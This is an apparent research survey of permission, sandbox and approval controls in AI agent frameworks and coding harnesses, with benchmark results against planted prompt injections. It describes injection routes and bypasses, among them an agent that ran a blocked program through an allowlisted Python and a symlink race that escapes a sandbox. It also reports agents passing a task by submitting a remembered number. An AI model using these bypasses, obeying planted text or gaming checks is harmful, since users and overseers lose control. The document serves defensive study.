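smolagents, from Hugging Face, is the only one whose main type of agent writes Python for every action and runs it locally by default. Its interpreter blocks most imports, but the maintainers warn that no local Python sandbox can be completely secure, and they recommend a container or a remote service for untrusted code. LangChain warns that its Python tool can delete files and make network requests on the host. AutoGen's local executor recommends Docker. Google named the ADK's local option `UnsafeLocalCodeExecutor`, which is perhaps the most effective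 warning of all, because the word appears in the program itself and a colleague reviewing the code will probably ask about it.

In CrewAI, a person reviews the result of a task after the agent has used its tools, so they can reject a bad report but can't prevent harm from the tool calls, such as a bad deletion. A setting on each tool takes effect before the action, as an approval prompt in a harness does.

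All of these frameworks let a developer give each agent in a team its own tools. For example, a research agent might have web search while a second agent has database access. This limits what each model can request, but local tools normally run in one program under one account. If the research agent also gets a tool that runs Python locally, its code can read the database password from the program's environment. The developer therefore has to set up separate processes or sandboxes to give the agents separate rights.

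### One approval from interrupt to resumption

LangGraph represents an agent as a graph whose nodes are ordinary functions. A developer can pause it anywhere inside a node, including in a tool. Suppose an agent has fixed the date test and wants to push its branch:

```
@tool
def push_branch(branch: str):
    """Push a branch to GitHub."""
    approved = interrupt({"action": "push", "branch": branch})
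    if approved:
        return run_push(branch)
    return "The user refused the push."
```

LangChain's *Interrupts* explains what happens when the model calls a tool like this:

1. The tool reaches `interrupt()`, and LangGraph suspends the run.
2. A component called a checkpointer saves the graph's state under a thread ID that the developer's program has chosen.
3. The program receives the action and the branch name and shows them to somebody, for instance in a web form. LangGraph waits as long as necessary.
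4. When the person agrees, the program starts the graph again with the same thread ID and the command `Command(resume=True)`. With a new ID it would start an empty run instead.
5. LangGraph loads the saved state and runs the node again from its beginning. This time `interrupt()` returns `True`, and the tool pushes the branch.

The pause lets an unattended agent ask for approval in the evening and continue the next morning, instead of having to refuse or approve every request. This works only if the developer picks a checkpointer that writes to a database, since the one in LangChain's short examples keeps the state in memory and loses it when the program stops. The branch may also change during a long wait, a risk that terminal prompts mostly avoid, so a careful tool would check the branch again before pushing.

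The fifth step can cause trouble because any code above the interrupt runs twice. If the tool uploaded an archive before asking about the push, it would upload it once without approval and again after the answer. Developers therefore need to put any code with a lasting effect below the interrupt.

The data type of the answer matters too. LangChain's approve-or-reject example tests the answer with a plain `if`, as the code above does. Python treats any non-empty text as true, so if a web form sent back the text "no", the tool would push the branch. Since version 1.2.12, developers can declare that the answer must be true or false, and LangGraph converts or rejects anything else. But if they describe the expected answer with a raw JSON Schema, LangGraph passes the schema to the form without checking the answer against it.

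A tool can also let the approver edit the action, which avoids a second attempt when the agent has nearly everything right. In one of LangChain's examples, the tool pauses before sending an email, and the approver can change the recipient, subject or body. Few approval prompts in coding harnesses allow such edits.

LangGraph doesn't verify who answers an interrupt. It uses the thread ID to load the run and passes on whatever value the program supplies, so the developer's program has to check that the person clicking "approve" is authorized to do so. The interrupt also protects only the tool that contains it. If the same agent has a general shell tool, it can use that tool to run `git push` without anyone's approval.

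### Why improvements to frameworks don't reach coding harnesses

None of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined imports a general framework. Their makers write their own agent loops, and even Gemini CLI doesn't use Google's own framework. A better interrupt in LangGraph would therefore not reach users of Codex CLI or OpenCode unless somebody added it to each harness separately.

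LangChain's Deep Agents is outside that group of eleven and runs on LangGraph, so it can use a control added to LangGraph. The other harnesses mostly get new ideas by copying each other. For example, OpenCode credits Cline and Gemini CLI in its source code for parts of its edit-matching method, and Hermes credits OpenCode in its own. A permission control could spread the same way, but each copy would need its own maintenance.

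Eight of the eleven harnesses support MCP, a shared standard, so a filter placed in front of MCP servers could work with all eight. But it would miss the shell and file tools built into most of them, the same limitation Progent ran into with OpenHands.

### Who may give OpenClaw instructions

OpenClaw is a personal assistant that runs continuously and that people reach through messaging services, so anybody who has its phone number can send it a message. Coding harnesses mostly don't have this problem. Someone who runs Codex in a terminal, for example, knows who typed the request.

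OpenClaw's central program is the Gateway. According to the project's *The trust boundary*, the Gateway holds the channel connections, settings and credentials, and by default accepts network connections only from its own machine. Two kinds of client connect to it. Operators are apps and command-line tools the owner uses to control the assistant. Nodes are devices, such as a Mac, on which the assistant can run commands.

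OpenClaw's *Security* describes the defaults for incoming messages. Suppose a developer has linked the assistant to WhatsApp and a stranger writes to it:

1. The Gateway replies with a pairing code and doesn't process the message.
2. The code expires after an hour, and each channel can have at most three requests waiting, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model MAESTRO Framework Analysis*.
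3. If the developer recognises the sender and approves the code, the Gateway adds the sender to a list of allowed people.
4. The assistant then acts on that person's messages, with whatever tools the developer has given it.

The assistant responds only in group chats on a list, and usually only when somebody mentions it by name. A few workplace channels skip the pairing step and trust every member of the workspace.

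Operators have finer-grained permissions. *Security & Permissions*, a third-party guide to the source code, lists six scopes: `admin` for changing settings and restarting, `read` for session history, `write` for sending messages and managing scheduled jobs, `approvals` for answering command requests, `pairing` for adding devices, and `talk-secrets` for voice settings. Each request to the Gateway needs a minimum scope. The command-line client has all six by default, while phone and web clients usually get fewer. Someone who stole a phone with only `read` could see old conversations but couldn't approve a command.

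These scopes apply to the apps that control the Gateway. They don't restrict what each person who talks to the assistant can have it do. According to OpenClaw's documentation, each Gateway is meant to have one trusted owner, and everyone who can message an assistant that has tools can direct those tools. Session IDs, like LangGraph's thread IDs, select a conversation but don't prove who is speaking. A team can share one assistant if its members trust each other and the assistant has its own machine and accounts. People who don't trust each other need separate Gateways and credentials, and ideally separate machines.

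Pairing controls who can start the assistant, but other people's words can still reach the model. If an approved colleague replies in a group to a message from a stranger who isn't on the list and asks the assistant to deal with it, the Gateway includes the quoted message in the model's input by default. Owners can limit the quotes and history it includes to those from allowed senders. The assistant can also send messages across services by default, so text planted in Slack could lead it to send something through WhatsApp. Owners can restrict that as well.

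### Commands without prompts or a sandbox

Once a message gets through, OpenClaw's default settings let the assistant run commands on the Gateway's machine and on paired devices without asking. The documentation calls this a deliberate choice for a trusted owner and advises people who need more protection to tighten the settings. The maintainers usually close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a defined boundary, such as a sandbox or an approval. This is consistent with their security model, but on a default installation planted text can do great damage without crossing any such boundary.

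OpenClaw's optional sandbox can use Docker, Podman, a remote machine or NVIDIA's OpenShell. OpenClaw's own comparison with Hermes confirms that the sandbox is off by default. According to Hermes's security policy, quoted in the same comparison, only the operating system can serve as a boundary against a hostile model.

When an owner turns on approvals in OpenClaw, each one covers the exact request and, where possible, the one local script that the command will run. In this respect, OpenClaw's approvals are stricter than those in most coding tools. If OpenClaw can't identify a single script for a command that starts an interpreter, it refuses to run the command. This partly solves the problem of approving `python setup.py` by its text. The script can still load other files, and the documentation recommends a sandbox for anything that needs a firm boundary.

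The documentation also includes a locked-down configuration that owners can copy. It blocks commands and file tools, gives each sender a separate session and leaves the assistant with little more than messaging. Owners can then turn tools back on as they need them. The built-in `openclaw security audit` command checks for risky combinations, such as an assistant with powerful tools in a group that anyone can use. Its automatic repair changes only a few things, including open group policies and loose file permissions. Both features help owners who know about them, but someone who installs the assistant and starts chatting gets the permissive settings.

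*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) argues that agents of this type are insecure by default because one loop combines untrusted input, independent action, extensions and privileged system access. OpenClaw's maintainers make a related criticism of other harnesses in their documentation. They point out that most keep the agent loop, the credentials and the shell in one process, so putting that process in a virtual machine leaves all three inside the same boundary. OpenClaw can instead keep credentials in the Gateway and run commands elsewhere, and OpenAI's Agents SDK adopted the same separation in 2026.

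If the owner has turned it on, the separation would stop a malicious script from reading the owner's Slack token. But an assistant misled by a planted message could still use the token through the Gateway.

### What OpenAI adds for its own staff

Lin (2026) reports in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that OpenAI runs OpenClaw agents internally with full access to its code. One of them, Androidclaw, answers questions in team channels. When somebody reports a broken build, it finds the change responsible and can fix it. An OpenAI engineer says it traced a vague complaint about glitchy streaming, published a fix with video evidence and merged the fix. The engineer doesn't mention whether a person approved the change. Claude Code's auto mode by default blocks an agent from merging a change that no human has approved.

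OpenAI combines several controls to run such agents:

- trusted control-plane services, meaning that the software which manages the agents is separate from the work they do;
- the Codex sandbox around that work;
- Auto-review for requests to go beyond the sandbox;
- an identity for each agent;
- observability, or records from which staff can reconstruct what an agent did.

The list covers most of what a default OpenClaw installation lacks. Identity matters more for an always-on agent than for one in a terminal. An agent that uses an employee's account has all of that employee's access, and its actions look like the employee's in every log. An agent with its own account can have narrower access, and an administrator can disable that account without locking the employee out.

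Auto-review also suits agents that work without a user watching. Trębacz and colleagues reported that Codex sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often with auto-review than with manual approval. That figure comes from coding sessions that an employee started. A persistent agent takes requests from many people and reads whatever they paste into a channel, which makes it harder for the reviewer to tell what the user authorised. Anthropic found that this was the judgment its own reviewer most often got wrong.

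OpenClaw Enterprise is meant to give other companies similar protection. The project began at OpenAI, which donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation, and Red Hat and NVIDIA have helped develop it. It lets several groups share one installation, with hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted work, and adds sandboxing, model reviews and fine-grained permissions. Companies can replace the harness, model or sandbox. Lin writes that most IT departments currently ban platforms like OpenClaw, which gives the developers a strong reason to make these protections work. In September the software was ready only for internal pilots, with version 1.0 due by the end of the year.

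### Isolating agents and tools from one another

Researchers have looked for ways to connect agents and tools without letting one compromised part control the rest. IsolateGPT, a research design from 2025, separates the apps within one assistant. Suppose the assistant has an email app and a travel app from another company. In an ordinary assistant, both apps' descriptions and results enter the same conversation, so text from the travel app can tell the model to forward the user's mail. IsolateGPT works as follows:

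1. A trusted program, the hub, receives the user's request and decides which app should handle it.
2. The app runs in its own isolated process, called a spoke, with its own model session and memory.
3. If the travel app needs a booking number from an email, its spoke sends a structured request to the hub.
4. The hub asks the user for permission and passes the request to the email app's spoke.

The travel app never has direct access to the mail. In the researchers' tests, IsolateGPT prevented many of the attacks that worked on an assistant without isolation, and it handled the same tasks. It increased running time by less than 30 percent for three-quarters of the queries and by more for the rest. The fourth step is the weak point because people approve most requests, and an assistant that combines apps all day would ask often.

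SAGA, another design from 2025, controls contact between agents that belong to different people. Each user registers their agents with a central service, the Provider, and states which other agents may contact them. When Ann's agent wants to arrange a meeting with Bob's, the Provider checks Bob's policy and, if it permits the contact, gives Ann's agent a one-time key. The two agents use the key to set up a token, which Ann's agent attaches to each message. In simplified form, Bob's agent accepts a message at time t, after n earlier ones, only if

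t < t_exp ∧ n < N,

where t_exp is the token's expiry time and N the number of messages it allows. Once either limit is reached, Ann's agent has to go back to the Provider. If Ann discovers that her agent is misbehaving, she can deactivate it there, and it can then do no more than use up the tokens it already has.

The researchers tested SAGA with several models and with agents in different parts of the world, and found minimal overhead and no loss in the agents' task performance. The low overhead is plausible because checking a token takes far less time than calling a language model. IsolateGPT has more overhead because it adds steps to the agent's work.

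OpenClaw's pairing resembles SAGA's contact policy, but an OpenClaw approval has no message limit and lasts until the owner removes the sender from the list. SAGA's limits would suit an always-on assistant that deals with other companies' agents. However, they restrict who can send messages and how many, not what the messages contain. If a planted instruction takes over Ann's agent while its token is valid, Bob's agent will still accept its next message.

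## How common each control is and what it does to attacks and to work

Most tests of agent controls cover one product or research design, and the people who built it often ran the test. For the broader HarnessSecurity-Bench, released in October 2026, Zhu and colleagues identified which controls 40 harnesses already have. They then switched nine kinds of control off and on in six of those harnesses and measured what changed.

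### A census of 40 harnesses

The researchers collected candidate harnesses from GitHub, vendors' material and security disclosures. They dropped open projects with fewer than 1,000 stars, abandoned projects and products whose controls they couldn't assess. That left 27 harnesses they class as open-source and 13 closed ones. They count Claude Code as open-source because they could read its leaked source code.

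They sorted the controls into ten kinds and looked for each kind in each harness as it stood at the end of August 2026. Of the 400 combinations of control and harness, they confirmed that the control was present in 205 and absent in 83. They couldn't determine whether it was present in the other 112.

| Control | Harnesses confirmed to have it | Opt-in | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only or planning mode | 31 | 30 | 1 |
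| Auto-approve mode | 30 | 26 | 4 |
| Permissions for MCP servers and other external tools | 29 | 7 | 22 |
| Command denylist | 24 | 10 | 14 |
| Audit log | 22 | 2 | 20 |
| Command allowlist | 18 | 16 | 2 |
| Limits on file paths | 18 | 4 | 14 |
| Network isolation | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Project trust | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Injection filter | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Of the 205 controls, 109 are opt-in, but that count overstates how much protection is off by default. It includes auto-approve, which removes protection and so is safer as an opt-in, and read-only mode, which a tool for editing code can hardly start in. Without those two rows, 53 of 144 controls are opt-in, a little over a third. Network isolation still looks neglected, since only Codex CLI, Cursor, Open Interpreter and the agent in the Zed editor have it on by default.

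Tools with the same "present" or "absent" label can also differ widely. Barbaste and colleagues found no list of dangerous commands in OpenCode, yet the census lists it as having an opt-in denylist, presumably because users can write their own deny rules. Pi is counted as having no auto-approve mode, but it doesn't ask for approval at all.

### Why closed products leave more unknowns

Two researchers and three language models (Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.2) rated every combination separately. They could rate a control as always on, on but possible to turn off, opt-in, absent or unknown. For any rating except unknown, a model had to cite the file and lines it relied on, and a program checked the citation. A rating became final if at least three of the five raters chose it. In the 18 cases without a majority, three researchers decided together.

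This method makes the ratings easy to audit, but three models that agreed could outvote both researchers. The models also agreed with each other less than the two researchers did. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.669 for the models and 0.911 for the researchers. The researchers' figure covers only the 192 combinations where both gave a definite rating, less than half of the census.

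Raters weren't allowed to call a control absent just because the documentation didn't mention it. They could confirm that a network rule, for example, was missing by checking the source code where it would have to be, but with only a vendor's help pages they couldn't tell a missing control from an undocumented one. As a result, 53 percent of the ratings for closed products are unknown, compared with 16 percent for the rest.

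The gap is widest for injection filters. Zhu and colleagues confirmed them in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, gptme and Goose, and rated all 13 closed products unknown. At least four products therefore have filters, and there may be more, because a vendor may prefer not to describe its filter to attackers.

### Switching each control off and on

The researchers tested the six harnesses from the open-source group that had at most one control rated absent or unknown: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. These six have more of the controls than most tools, so the results are weak evidence about tools like Aider, which lacks six of the ten. All six ran the same model, GLM-5.2, so that differences between them would come from the harness.

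The 23 tasks include bug repairs, new features and data analysis, in languages from Python to Ruby. Each control has its own two to four tasks. The user's request is always harmless, but the project or the services it uses contain planted material that presents a harmful action as a routine step. One trial goes like this:

1. The researchers start a fresh container with a copy of the project. They set the control to off or on and keep the other settings fixed.
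2. The agent works until it stops or reaches a limit of eight hours.
3. Programs outside the container check for the work the user requested and, separately, for the effects the attacker wanted. They examine files, databases and records of what a server received, and ignore what the agent says it did.
4. The researchers repeat each combination ten times. The whole experiment took 2,500 trials.

Utility is the percentage of checks on the requested work that pass, and attack success is the percentage of attack checks that pass. Most tasks have several of each. For example, a job-scheduling task has nine checks on the work and five on the attack. An attack success rate of 50 percent can therefore mean that the attack fully succeeded in half the runs, or that it partly succeeded in every run.

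| Control | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Utility, off | Utility, on | Harnesses compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approve mode | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% | 6 |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% | 6 |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% | 6 |
| Command allowlist | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% | 6 |
| Command denylist | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% | 4 |
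| Limits on file paths | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% | 4 |
| MCP permissions | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% | 6 |
| Project trust | 75.3% | 40.3% | 100% | 80.0% | 5 |
| Injection filter | 26.7% | 23.3% | 85.0% | 83.1% | 1 |

The table leaves out harnesses in which the researchers couldn't test both settings. It also can't be used to rank the controls, because each one was tested against different attacks on different tasks. For example, read-only mode could have cut attack success by at most 8.3 points, because only 8.3 percent of the attack checks passed without it.

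### Controls that block the work as well

Network isolation stopped nearly every attack in the tasks tested but lowered utility by 24.5 points. Almost all of the loss came from steps that needed the network, which accounted for 161 of the 162 additional failed checks. Checks on the code itself passed about as often as they did without it.

One task closely resembles the date-test example, where a package was missing. The agent has to repair a project's dependencies, which means downloading packages from a registry, and the installation also triggers a hidden connection to the attacker. In Claude Code, isolation cut attack success on this task from 100 percent to zero and utility from 96 to 76 percent. The agent's code worked, but the agent couldn't download the packages. A proxy that allowed connections only to the registry might have avoided the loss of utility.

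Read-only mode has the same problem more obviously, since 347 of the 367 work checks it caused to fail required the agent to save a change. Its benefit is also uncertain, because attacks succeeded in only 10 of 120 checks without it and 1 of 120 with it.

### Controls that leave room for the work

On average, a command allowlist halved attack success and lowered utility by 1.5 points, but its effect varied widely between tools. Attack success fell from 100 to 23.3 percent in Claude Code but only from 100 to 95 percent in gptme. In one run of Qwen Code, the harness refused to run a harmful program directly, and the agent later started it through Python, which was on the allowlist. By every check, the agent completed the task and the attack succeeded. In another run, the agent finished the same task without the harmful program, so the task didn't require it.

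Limits on file paths either stopped the attacks completely or had little or no effect. In Codex CLI and gptme, attack success fell from at least 90 percent to zero. In Claude Code it stayed at 97.5 percent, and in Qwen Code it fell only from 92.5 to 90 percent. Codex enforces its limit through the operating system, not just in the harness's file tools, which may explain the difference.

The effect of MCP permissions also depended on the task. In two tasks, the attacker needed a tool that the agent didn't, and removing access to it stopped the attack completely in 11 of 12 combinations of task and harness. In the third task, the attacker could use tools that the agent needed, and the permissions helped little.

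Project trust lowered utility by 20 points only because Gemini CLI refused to start in an untrusted folder in all 40 runs. This prevented every attack, but also all the work. The other four harnesses finished all their work, and the attack success rate against them fell from 75.8 to 50.4 percent. But attacks placed in the project's instruction file still succeeded every time in all four, even though the folder was untrusted.

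The injection filter had almost no effect. It adds a warning when it finds recognisable injection phrases, but the planted text read like ordinary workflow instructions. In gptme, the only harness where the researchers could turn the filter on and off, 14 of 60 attack checks passed with it and 16 without it, a difference that could easily be chance.

### How a restriction can raise utility

An agent with a denylist finished more of its work than one without, because an attack can also spoil the result the user wanted. In one task, the planted steps led agents to put secret material into a report, which made the report unacceptable. The denylist blocked that action, and the report passed. Reports like these, from Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot, account for 15 of the 29 additional checks that passed.

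The gain therefore depends on there being an attack. On a task without one, the denylist has no damage to prevent, so it can only leave utility unchanged or reduce it.

The evidence that denylists reduce attacks also comes from a single task, because no attack succeeded in the other task with or without the list. In the task where attacks did succeed, configured lists held the success rate to 10 percent or less in four harnesses, while gptme's built-in list left it at 80 percent. A denylist appears to work when it includes the command the attack uses. This helps explain why, in the CapScope test, a denylist made almost no difference against attacks that looked like normal edits.

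### What skipping approval changed

Auto-approve had the largest effect on attacks, and that effect varied widely between harnesses. When auto-approve was off, a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered permission requests in place of a user.

| Harness | Attack success, with reviewer | Attack success, auto-approve | Utility, with reviewer | Utility, auto-approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI | 81.7% | 96.7% | 95.4% | 96.2% |
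| Claude Code | 43.3% | 100% | 94.6% | 93.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 3.3% | 100% | 94.6% | 96.9% |
| gptme | 45.0% | 100% | 66.9% | 97.7% |
| Qwen Code | 0% | 90.0% | 50.0% | 94.6% |
| GitHub Copilot | 1.7% | 86.7% | 60.8% | 93.1% |

In Gemini CLI, review stopped nearly all of the attacks and lowered utility by about two points. In Qwen Code, a fork of Gemini CLI, it stopped all of the attacks but reduced the work completed by almost half. Review changed little in Codex CLI, probably because Codex requests approval for few actions, which gave the reviewer few chances to intervene.

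These results suggest that approvals can improve safety without reducing productivity. The same model reviewed requests in every harness, so the differences must come largely from which actions each harness submits for approval and what the agent does after a refusal. The figures don't include the time a real user would spend answering requests, which is what drives people to auto-approve.

### From the benchmark to ordinary use

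The researchers planted an attack in every task, so the 95.6 percent attack success rate under auto-approve doesn't measure how often ordinary sessions lead to harm. To decide whether a control is worth using, a user also needs to know how often attacks occur and how much damage they do.

Let p be the share of tasks that contain such an attack, ΔA the reduction in attack success and ΔU the loss of utility. Let h be the harm of one successful attack, measured in finished tasks. If utility falls equally on tasks with and without an attack, a control is worth having when

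p × ΔA × h > ΔU.

Nobody knows p. If it were 1 in 1,000, the break-even points would be roughly these:

| Control | Utility lost, in points | Attack success removed, in points | How many finished tasks an attack must cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command allowlist | 1.5 | 48.1 | 30 |
| Review instead of auto-approve | 18.3 | 66.4 | 280 |
| Network isolation | 24.5 | 56.3 | 440 |
| Read-only mode | 34.0 | 7.5 | 4,500 |

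The theft of a cloud administrator's key could easily cost a company more than 440 small programming tasks are worth, so network isolation may be worthwhile even when attacks are rare. Isolation makes much less sense for a hobby project on a machine with no secrets. Keeping an agent read-only for the whole job is hard to justify on these numbers, although it doesn't get in the way when the user only wants an explanation.

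A different model could produce very different figures. With GLM-5.2 and auto-approve, every attack check in Claude Code showed that the attack had succeeded. In the Trajectory Labs comparison, attacks on Anthropic's models almost never succeeded, even with approvals bypassed. The two tests used different attacks, but the gap is large enough that the GLM-5.2 rates shouldn't be applied to other models.

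In the benchmark, Qwen3.8-27B stood in for the user and decided which requests to approve. A real user would probably approve more of them, so the agent would finish more work but more attacks would succeed. The benchmark also doesn't cover overeager agents, which can do harm without an attacker.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) reports a "safe-useful rate", the share of runs in which the agent finishes the task and the attack fails. Separate averages for task completion and attack success can't show how often both happen in the same run. When users asked agents to run a project's tests, the agents finished the task in 68.7 percent of runs, but only 34.9 percent of runs were also safe. The attack therefore succeeded in about half of the runs in which the agent finished the task. The safe-useful rate also varied with the kind of task, which is another reason not to apply one benchmark's figures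 to everyday work.

### The cost of restrictions when nobody attacks

HarnessSecurity-Bench measures utility only in projects with planted attacks, so it can't show how much a control interferes with ordinary work. Smaller tests suggest that the interference can be substantial. In *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026), agents completed 68 of 69 sessions of harmless work without an access list for their tools and 60 of 68 with one. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) observed no harm from attacks in a restrictive sandbox, but agents there completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another.

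Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, studied this cost on a much larger scale. They planted no attacks, so their results say nothing about protection. Twelve pairs of model and harness each attempted the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 three times under each of three policies:

- Under the open policy, the agent runs as root, the administrator account on Linux, with free use of the network and disk.
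- Under the non-root policy, it runs as an ordinary user but keeps its access to the network and disk.
- The strict policy also limits the network to 205 domains that developers commonly need, makes most of the disk read-only and blocks every way to regain administrator rights. The researchers based it on a US government security standard.

The operating system and a proxy enforce the limits. Nobody tells the agent about them, so it finds out from error messages.

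| Model and harness | Tasks solved, open | Tasks solved, non-root | Tasks solved, strict | Added cost, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29% |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 77.5% | 68.2% | 65.2% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21% |
| GLM-5.2 in Terminus-2 | 73.4% | 59.6% | 55.8% | 31% |
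| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16% |

All twelve pairs solved fewer tasks and cost more under the strict policy. Grok 4.5's solve rate fell the least, by 7.1 points, but its cost more than doubled. Claude Sonnet 5's solve rate fell 18.3 points, while its cost rose by only a fifth. GLM-5.2, the model in HarnessSecurity-Bench, dropped 17.6 points even with no attacker present.

Averaged over the twelve pairs, success fell from about 74 percent to 61 percent when the agent lost root access, and only to 59 percent when the other limits were added. This suggests that a generous list of allowed domains reduces success far less than cutting the network off. It doesn't prove that the network list and the read-only disk have little effect on their own, because an agent that already can't install system packages as an ordinary user loses little more when the system folders become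 read-only.

### What fails under a strict policy

Some of the loss comes from seven of the 89 tasks that no agent could properly complete under the strict policy. Six require changes to protected parts of the system, and one needs a dataset from a host that isn't on the list. Agents still passed the dataset task in 13 runs by submitting the expected number, perhaps from memory, because the test checked only the number. On the other 82 tasks, average success fell from 72.5 to 65.1 percent, a drop about half as large as on the full set.

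Some tests were also too narrow. In one task, agents built the database program SQLite in the project folder, as instructed, but the test checked only the system's usual locations, and every run under the strict policy failed. When Davidovich and colleagues made the test accept the project folder as well, 80.6 percent passed. The main scores still use the original tests, so they slightly overstate the harm.

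Agents rarely gave up on the 82 possible tasks. The share of runs that ended early barely changed, from 2.4 to 2.7 percent, but the share that hit the time limit rose from 12.0 to 16.4 percent, and the share that ended with a wrong solution from 12.8 to 15.5 percent.

The losses were concentrated in tasks where the usual method no longer worked. On 50 of the 82 tasks, Terminal-Bench's own solution still ran under the strict policy, and agents' success rate fell only from 73.8 to 71.8 percent. On the other 32, the researchers had to write a new solution to show that the task could still be done, and success fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent. A company can therefore estimate how much a policy will hinder its agents by first running its normal build and test procedures under that policy.

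The strict policy made even successful runs more expensive. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times under the open policy and 100 times under the strict one on a task that involves compiling CompCert, a C compiler. The success rate was 84 percent under both policies, but the median cost nearly tripled under the strict one. Nearly all of the increase came from workarounds, such as building missing tools from source when the agent couldn't install them.

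Agents also wasted effort on connections that could never work. About a third of the strict-policy runs with complete records had at least one blocked action. Runs that hit the network limit had 10.5 refused connections on average, and the researchers estimate that 62 percent of all refusals were repeat attempts at a destination the proxy had already blocked. Package managers retry automatically, so the model didn't necessarily choose to repeat them. Errors that looked final, such as a read-only disk, led to no repeats. A clear message that the host is off limits might reduce the wasted effort, as ActPlane's explanations seem to have done for blocked commands.

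## Why some controls are adopted and others are not

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues compared 59 research papers with 21 agent products and sorted the security controls they found into five categories.

| Category | Papers about it | Products that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on scope, such as permitted folders | 4 | 16 |
| Approval of actions as they come up | 5 | 15 |
| Written policies | 13 | 14 |
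| Trust labels on data | 8 | 0 |
| Intent anchoring, which checks each action against the user's request | 5 | 0 |

They conclude that researchers favour controls that no product uses and neglect the ones in use. Their own counts only partly support this, because 22 papers cover the three categories that products use, while 13 cover the two they found in no product, intent anchoring and trust labels. The finding is out of date for intent anchoring, which Claude Code's auto mode now does by default. It has held up better for trust labels. OpenHands and Hermes put markers around untrusted text, but these don't count as trust labels because the model can ignore them.

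Wang and colleagues argue that if 21 makers independently chose to rely on people, human control must work better than the alternatives. But makers also copy each other, and they may choose a control because it takes little work to build or because users complain about it less.

### Friction

Users dislike interruptions, and makers say this is one reason they change their products. Trębacz and colleagues present Auto-review as the remedy for users switching to full access, writing overly broad rules or approving commands they didn't understand. Anthropic cited its figures on approvals and bypass mode when it made auto mode the default in August, and in October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. One customer, Gusto, adopted auto mode because prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely.

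This is good evidence of a cause, because the makers collected the data, gave their reason and then changed the default. But they also had other motives. Anthropic reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25 percent more pull requests, and that the mode makes models built for long tasks more practical. A company that sells such models would want fewer interruptions even if people answered every prompt correctly.

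Friction also doesn't explain what makers choose instead of prompts. Anthropic notes in its documentation that a sandbox reduces prompts too, yet Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Zed, which makes a code editor with its own agent, responded to the same complaint about tedious approvals by turning on a sandbox for all users in release 1.14.

A sandbox also causes friction when it blocks a download, which may be why the two companies chose differently. Zed tries to balance security and convenience in its default limits, noting in its documentation that "a disabled sandbox is not a very effective sandbox." The drawback of a reviewer is that every check uses extra tokens. Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for those tokens a week before the new default took effect.

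### The cost of a sandbox and who should provide it

Barbaste and colleagues rank native sandboxing among the features that take the most code, at several thousand lines in each harness that has it. Of the eight harnesses in their April edition, the two largest, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, were also the only two with sandboxes on several operating systems. They inferred that larger harnesses tend to have sandboxes. This pattern no longer held once the July edition added three harnesses, because Hermes and OpenCode are about as large as Codex CLI and Gemini CLI but have no sandbox of their own.

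Hermes's developers put a lot of work into security. The approval module alone has 3,200 lines, and other code scans instruction files, memory and skills for planted instructions. With that much effort, they could probably have built a sandbox for at least one operating system.

Tool makers don't have to write a sandbox from scratch either. Claude Code's sandbox uses a runtime that Anthropic designed for reuse, and Pi's users can add the same runtime as an extension. In March 2026, an outside contributor offered OpenCode the code for a shell sandbox (Capitella (2026), in *Configurable sandboxing for Bash commands on linux/macos*). OpenCode still had no sandbox in July, so the offer of free code wasn't enough to get one adopted, whatever the reason.

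Writing the first version is only part of the cost, because a sandbox has to withstand people who are trying to break it. Zed gives an example that its own sandbox has to catch:

1. A malicious agent can already write to the folder `/foo`. It asks for write access to `/foo/bar`, which looks harmless because the folder is inside `/foo`.
2. At the same time, a second sub-agent tries to replace `/foo/bar` with a symbolic link to the user's home directory.
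3. If the swap happens after the user clicks "allow" but before the sandbox starts, the sandbox makes the whole home directory writable.
4. The agent adds the attacker's key to the list of SSH keys that the computer accepts, and the attacker can log in.

The gap usually lasts a few hundred microseconds, but an attacker can keep trying. Zed's sandbox detects the swap and refuses to run the command. Small projects may reasonably doubt that they would find every such flaw.

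The maintainers who ship no sandbox mostly give a different reason: isolation isn't the harness's job. OpenCode's security policy describes the permission system as a "UX feature" that helps users stay aware of what the agent is doing, and directs anyone who needs real isolation to a container. Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* goes further. It calls every check inside the agent's own process "a heuristic operating on an attacker-influenced string" and counts only the operating system as a boundary.

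Hermes doesn't use that boundary by default. In an April version of Nous Research's *Hermes Agent Security Policy* (2026), commands run directly on the user's machine unless the user chooses a container. The policy assumes that each installation has one trusted operator. Nous Research's guide for work machines describes running commands off the user's machine as the strongest isolation, so the company knows that its default is weaker.

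Zed's developers agree that text rules can't stop a determined attacker, but they turned a sandbox on by default, while Hermes and OpenCode leave isolation to the user. The argument that only the operating system can contain an agent therefore doesn't explain the difference. That argument is also convenient for a project that doesn't want to maintain a sandbox.

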